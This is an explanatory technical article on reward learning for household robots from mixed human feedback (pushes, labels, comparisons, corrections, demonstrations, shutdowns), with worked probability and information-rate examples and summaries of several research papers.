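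| Push | Probability if careful | Probability if hurried | Probability of "careful" after this push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 25 cm | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 50 cm | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 75 cm | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

A push of 25 centimetres away from the laptop is evidence that the owner is hurried, because a careful owner would probably have pushed farther.

For an action label, the options are the available actions, and Jeon and colleagues note that Q-values can replace the rewards of whole trajectories. Suppose the household's rule gives the right action for the mug a Q-value of 1 and the other two actions 0. With β = 3, the teacher names the right action with probability 0.91 and each wrong one with probability 0.045. If all three rules were equally likely beforehand, the answer "shelf" raises the probability of the shelf rule to 0.91.

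The account also applies to signals that don't look like choices. When a person switches the robot off, they are choosing between that and letting it continue. "Off" stands for the trajectory so far followed by standing still, so the robot learns that the person prefers this to what it was about to do. Pressing −1 means the trajectory was worse than the one the person expected, which fits the finding that people judge a learner against its past behaviour.

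### When the robot assumes the wrong alternatives

People rarely see a list of their options when they push a robot's arm or give a demonstration, so the engineer has to guess what the options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the robot infer a worse reward, and the error can be severe when the feedback is a push.

Suppose a cupboard beside the robot's path limits the owner to two options, not pushing the arm or pushing it 25 centimetres. A careful owner chooses the push with probability 0.73 and a hurried one with probability 0.27, so the push should raise the probability of "careful" to 0.73. If the software still counts pushes of up to 75 centimetres as possible, that probability falls to 0.27 instead. After three independent pushes of this kind, the robot gives "hurried" a probability of 0.95, when it should give that probability to "careful".

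Action labels carry the same risk. Suppose the robot's app has buttons for "shelf" and "dishwasher" but none for "leave it". An owner who wants the mug left alone has to press one of the two, and presses "shelf" half the time. A "shelf" press should therefore keep the probability that the owner wants the mug left alone at one third. Software that assumes the owner could have answered "leave it" lowers that probability to 0.045, so the robot nearly rules out what the owner actually wants.

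More feedback makes both errors worse. Lowering β weakens the wrong conclusion but doesn't correct it. The remedy is to record what the person could actually have done, such as which buttons the screen showed and how far the arm could move. If the set of available options is still uncertain, the software can treat it as another unknown and give some probability to the person having had fewer options.

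A robot that learns from several channels also has to assume how the messages relate to each other. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate messages, which is correct if the messages are independent once the reward is fixed. Suppose the owner shouts "no!" and then pushes the arm, and each message alone would multiply the odds of "careful" by 4. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 16. But if the owner is expressing the same judgement twice, the factor should be close to 4.

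The kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this choice meta-choice. An owner who switches the robot off instead of nudging it has probably seen something worse than a slightly wrong route. But this inference must account for which kinds of feedback the owner could have given. If the owner was standing by the switch and couldn't reach the arm, switching the robot off is only weak evidence of how bad the route was.

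### Information per minute

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than corrections or demonstrations, because comparisons can rank any two trajectories. A correction only ranks trajectories that start in the same state. Corrections therefore can't teach a robot whether spilling some tea from a mug is worse than chipping a plate, because the robot starts the two trajectories holding different objects. The proof compares how much each kind of feedback could reveal about the reward if the teacher's choices always matched it, and doesn't account for how long the feedback takes to give.

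To do so, an engineer needs the information in one message and the time it takes. An error-free choice among four equally likely actions supplies 2 bits. If the teacher errs with probability e, and each wrong option is then equally likely, a choice among k equally likely options supplies

log₂ k − H(e) − e log₂(k − 1) bits

where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). For a comparison, k is 2 and the last term is 0. Every time and error rate in the following table is an assumption.

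| Message | Time | Error rate | Bits per message | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names one of four actions | 10 s | 0% | 2.00 | 12.0 |
| Names one of four actions | 10 s | 10% | 1.37 | 8.2 |
| Compares two 10-second movements | 25 s | 25% | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| Compares two still images | 5 s | 10% | 0.53 | 6.4 |
| Walks over and demonstrates one of four actions | 60 s | 30% | 0.64 | 0.6 |

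Labelling an action without error gives more than 25 times as much information per minute as comparing two movements. But if the teacher has to walk over and operate unfamiliar controls to give the label, comparing still images gives about ten times as much information per minute as labelling. When both kinds of feedback have a 10 percent error rate, labelling gives less information per minute than comparing images once a label takes more than 13 seconds. If a label takes 10 seconds, the same happens once the error rate for labelling exceeds about 17 percent.

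Interruptions can matter more than either. Suppose a person needs a minute to return to their own work after each session. A single action label with a 10 percent error rate then takes 70 seconds and provides 1.2 bits per minute. Ten labels in one session take 160 seconds and provide 5.1 bits per minute, while 20 image comparisons take the same time and provide 4.0. Unless the robot needs an answer immediately, as when the mug is already tipping, asking questions in batches may help more than changing the kind of feedback.

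These rates are comparable only if the messages address the same uncertainty. A bit about where the mug goes doesn't help a robot that is unsure how close it may come to the laptop. A robot choosing among four actions also has at most 2 bits to learn about one mug, so a second label for the same mug mostly repeats the first. A comparison of still images can't reveal a preference about speed, however quickly the person answers.

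An engineer can measure the time and error rate for each kind of feedback instead of assuming them. The engineer can time 20 messages of each kind, including the time people need to understand the question. Some of the questions should have known answers so that the engineer can count errors. The people tested should be those who will teach the robot, because a developer who knows its camera and controls will be faster and more accurate.

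### Head-to-head results with simulated teachers

Jeon and colleagues compared demonstrations with comparisons in eight simulated grid worlds, four for learning and four for testing. The learner could ask ten questions to work out how much each of three features mattered. Demonstrations taught it most at the beginning, when it knew little about the reward, but comparisons became the better choice later. A learner that could choose between the two got better final results than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions than one limited to comparisons. The simulated teacher made no errors. A full demonstration and a comparison each counted as one question, and counting minutes instead would have favoured comparisons more.

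*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments. Six of the environments involved walking, running or swimming bodies, three involved driving, and one had a robot arm sweep an object into a hole. The teacher was a program with access to the true reward and to well-trained policies. It could rate a segment of behaviour from 1 to 10, compare two segments, correct a segment, or give a demonstration. It could also score a group of similar states and actions, which the paper calls descriptive feedback, or compare two such groups.

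Across the environments, other types of feedback matched or beat pairwise comparison, the usual choice in this kind of research. The two descriptive types generally performed best, although demonstrations were best in the swimming task. In some environments, no type of feedback worked nearly as well as training on the true reward.

This ranking depends heavily on how the program produced the feedback. It computed each descriptive score as the average true reward of a group of states and actions. Each state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. No person could accurately score such a list by looking at it, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this feedback from people would be difficult. Each data set also contained 10,000 messages, which would take a person almost 28 hours to supply at an assumed 10 seconds per message.

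The researchers also added errors to the feedback, scaled to be comparable across all six types. Descriptive feedback was the most robust, and moderate errors sometimes improved the robot's final performance, especially with corrections. Real error rates probably differ between types, since people may find it easier to compare two movements than to demonstrate one. Errors in the simulated comparisons also mostly affected segments with similar rewards, which the researchers note may underestimate slips and misunderstandings.

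Learned rewards that agreed closely with the true reward did not reliably produce better behaviour. Simulated humanoids walked at close to expert level even with learned rewards that agreed poorly with the true reward, while a four-legged robot did not reach high performance despite high agreement. Engineers who check how well a learned reward predicts the teacher's answers therefore also need to test the robot's behaviour.

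Averaging the rewards learned from all six types of feedback worked as well as the best single type for a running robot, but no better than the average single type for a walking one. In preliminary experiments, every pair of types without corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections had performed worst in that setting, and adding them often made a combination worse.

### Results with real people

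In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) began by using 15 simulated people to compare every mix of these three kinds of feedback. Each simulated person taught a robot arm to carry a cup close to a table and away from a laptop, giving six pieces of feedback per task. The arm moved better after two pieces of each kind than after six of one kind or three each of two kinds.

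Corrections alone, and corrections with demonstrations, did better than the other mixes of feedback. But the robot updated its reward after every correction, whereas it received all the demonstrations before its first update. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the teacher seeing what the robot had learned before giving the next correction.

Mehta and Losey then ran a study with 15 people, five for each of three tasks. Every participant taught the arm with four learning algorithms and gave six messages to each. The new algorithm, which received two messages of each kind, produced better movements than all three others when the arm had to keep its distance from the person, and better than two of them on the other tasks. Participants also thought it learned the task better. The algorithms differed in many ways besides the mix of feedback, so the study doesn't show that three kinds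 of feedback are better than one.

Participants did not rate the four algorithms significantly differently on how easy it was to give feedback or on whether they liked giving different types, so there is no sign that people find several channels easier or more enjoyable. With 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) cites a 2021 study, *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein), as finding that people are generally willing to use more than one format, but this doesn't show that they teach better that way.

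With two of the rival algorithms, participants could correct part of a movement instead of demonstrating all of it. They kept giving full demonstrations, because after two demonstrations the robot was still far from doing what they wanted. Corrections save effort only once most of the movement is right, so a teacher who never uses them may be responding sensibly to a robot that performs badly.

### One reward model for three channels

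To combine the channels, Mehta and Losey convert every message into comparisons between trajectories. A neural network gives each state a score, and the score R of a trajectory is the sum over its states. The software trains the network as follows:

1. For a demonstration, it makes slightly deformed copies and trains the network to score the original higher than the copies.
2. For a correction, it trains the network to score the corrected segment higher than the robot's original segment, and higher than deformed copies of the correction.
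3. For a preference, it trains the network to score the trajectories in the order the person ranked them.

Each comparison adds −ln P to the training loss, where P is the probability that the softmax rule gives to the better trajectory. If the network scores a demonstration at 1.2 and a deformed copy at 0.8, P is 0.60 and the loss is 0.51. If training moves the scores to 2 and 0, P rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

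The more comparisons the software makes from one kind of feedback, the more weight that kind carries. A demonstration with 50 deformed copies would outweigh a single ranked pair 50 to 1 unless the engineer adjusted the numbers. Mehta and Losey gave all three kinds equal weight, which suits teachers who are equally reliable in each. For someone who steers badly but judges well, the software should make fewer copies of their demonstrations and give their rankings more weight.

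The deformed copies are also an assumed set of alternatives. If the owner's hand shakes during a demonstration, some copies may be smoother, and so better, than the original, but the network still learns to prefer the original.

The software trains three networks and averages their scores. To choose a comparison, it looks for two trajectories that the networks confidently rank in different orders. It then calculates the best path directly from the learned scores instead of having the arm try out movements beside a person. Teaching and learning together took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for the two competing algorithms that used trial and error. The time difference may also have influenced which algorithm participants preferred.

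Because the network scores states directly, nobody has to list the relevant features beforehand. Mehta and Losey compared it with two methods that build the reward from listed features, using ten simulated people who each gave 20 messages. With all the features available, the network did no better than the other methods, and it did worse than both on a task that required carrying a cup upright. It beat both methods on two of three tasks when one feature was missing, and on all three when every feature was missing. Listing features is therefore the better choice when an engineer knows what matters, while the network is more useful when people may teach the robot something nobody anticipated.

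### Choosing the state and the format of a question

A robot that can ask for several kinds of feedback has to decide which to request, as well as which state to ask about. Anand and Saisubramanian designed a method for a robot that knows its task but not its side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. The robot repeats these steps until it has used up a budget for questions:

1. It groups states with similar features, such as those with a vase on carpet and those with a vase on a hard floor.
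2. It selects states from every group, with more from groups where recent answers differed most from its predictions.
3. It chooses a format for its questions. It favours formats that have been informative, that cost the person little and that the person is likely to answer, and also tries formats it has seldom used.
4. It asks, and trains a program to predict whether each action causes no damage, mild damage or severe damage.

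The predictions become penalties of 0, 5 and 10, which the robot takes into account when it plans its route.

A simple version of the trade-off in step 3 scores each kind of feedback by multiplying the expected information by the chance of an answer and dividing by the effort required. Suppose a correction would supply 0.8 bits and take 4 units of effort, but has only a 50 percent chance of being given because the owner is often out of the room. It scores 0.10. A request for approval that supplies 0.3 bits, takes 1 unit of effort and has a 90 percent chance of an answer scores 0.27, so the robot asks for approval. If the owner is standing beside the robot, the chance of a correction might rise to 90 percent and the effort fall to 2 units. The correction then scores 0.36, and the robot should ask for it instead.

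In four simulated environments, the method caused about as much damage as the best alternative ways of choosing questions, or less. Avoiding damage sometimes took longer. In the vase environment, the average cost of reaching the goal was 63, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 54 for one that knew the true penalties.

Corrections were the most efficient single format, and most others worked better when combined with them. The best order depended on the task. The robot learned to push a box better when it compared its plan with the person's demonstrated actions before asking for corrections, but the reverse order worked better with the vases. This is evidence against a fixed schedule, including the one Jeon and colleagues found in their grid worlds, and in favour of letting the robot adapt.

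The poor results for rankings are less conclusive because of how the software interprets a ranking. The simulated person chooses the safer of two actions, and the software records that action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable. It therefore mislabels one action whenever both are safe or both would break a vase. Corrections have a similar problem because the software treats every action except the one the person substituted as unacceptable, although an owner who steers the robot left around a vase may have been equally happy for it to go right.

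The method also requires knowing in advance how likely the person is to answer in each format and how much effort each format takes. An engineer could estimate both from the first few sessions. But a person who ignores requests for corrections at dinner time may answer them readily at another hour, so a single response rate could make the robot abandon a useful format. The method also assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and Anand and Saisubramanian leave tests with real people to future work.

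When a robot receives several kinds of feedback, the engineer can check the reward model by training it on one kind and having it predict another. If a model trained only on pushes predicts 5 of 20 comparisons correctly, it has probably learned the opposite of what the person wants, since guessing would do that badly only about 2 percent of the time. The robot beside the cupboard would fail in this way, because its owner's short pushes would suggest someone in a hurry, while the owner kept choosing the longer route around the laptop.
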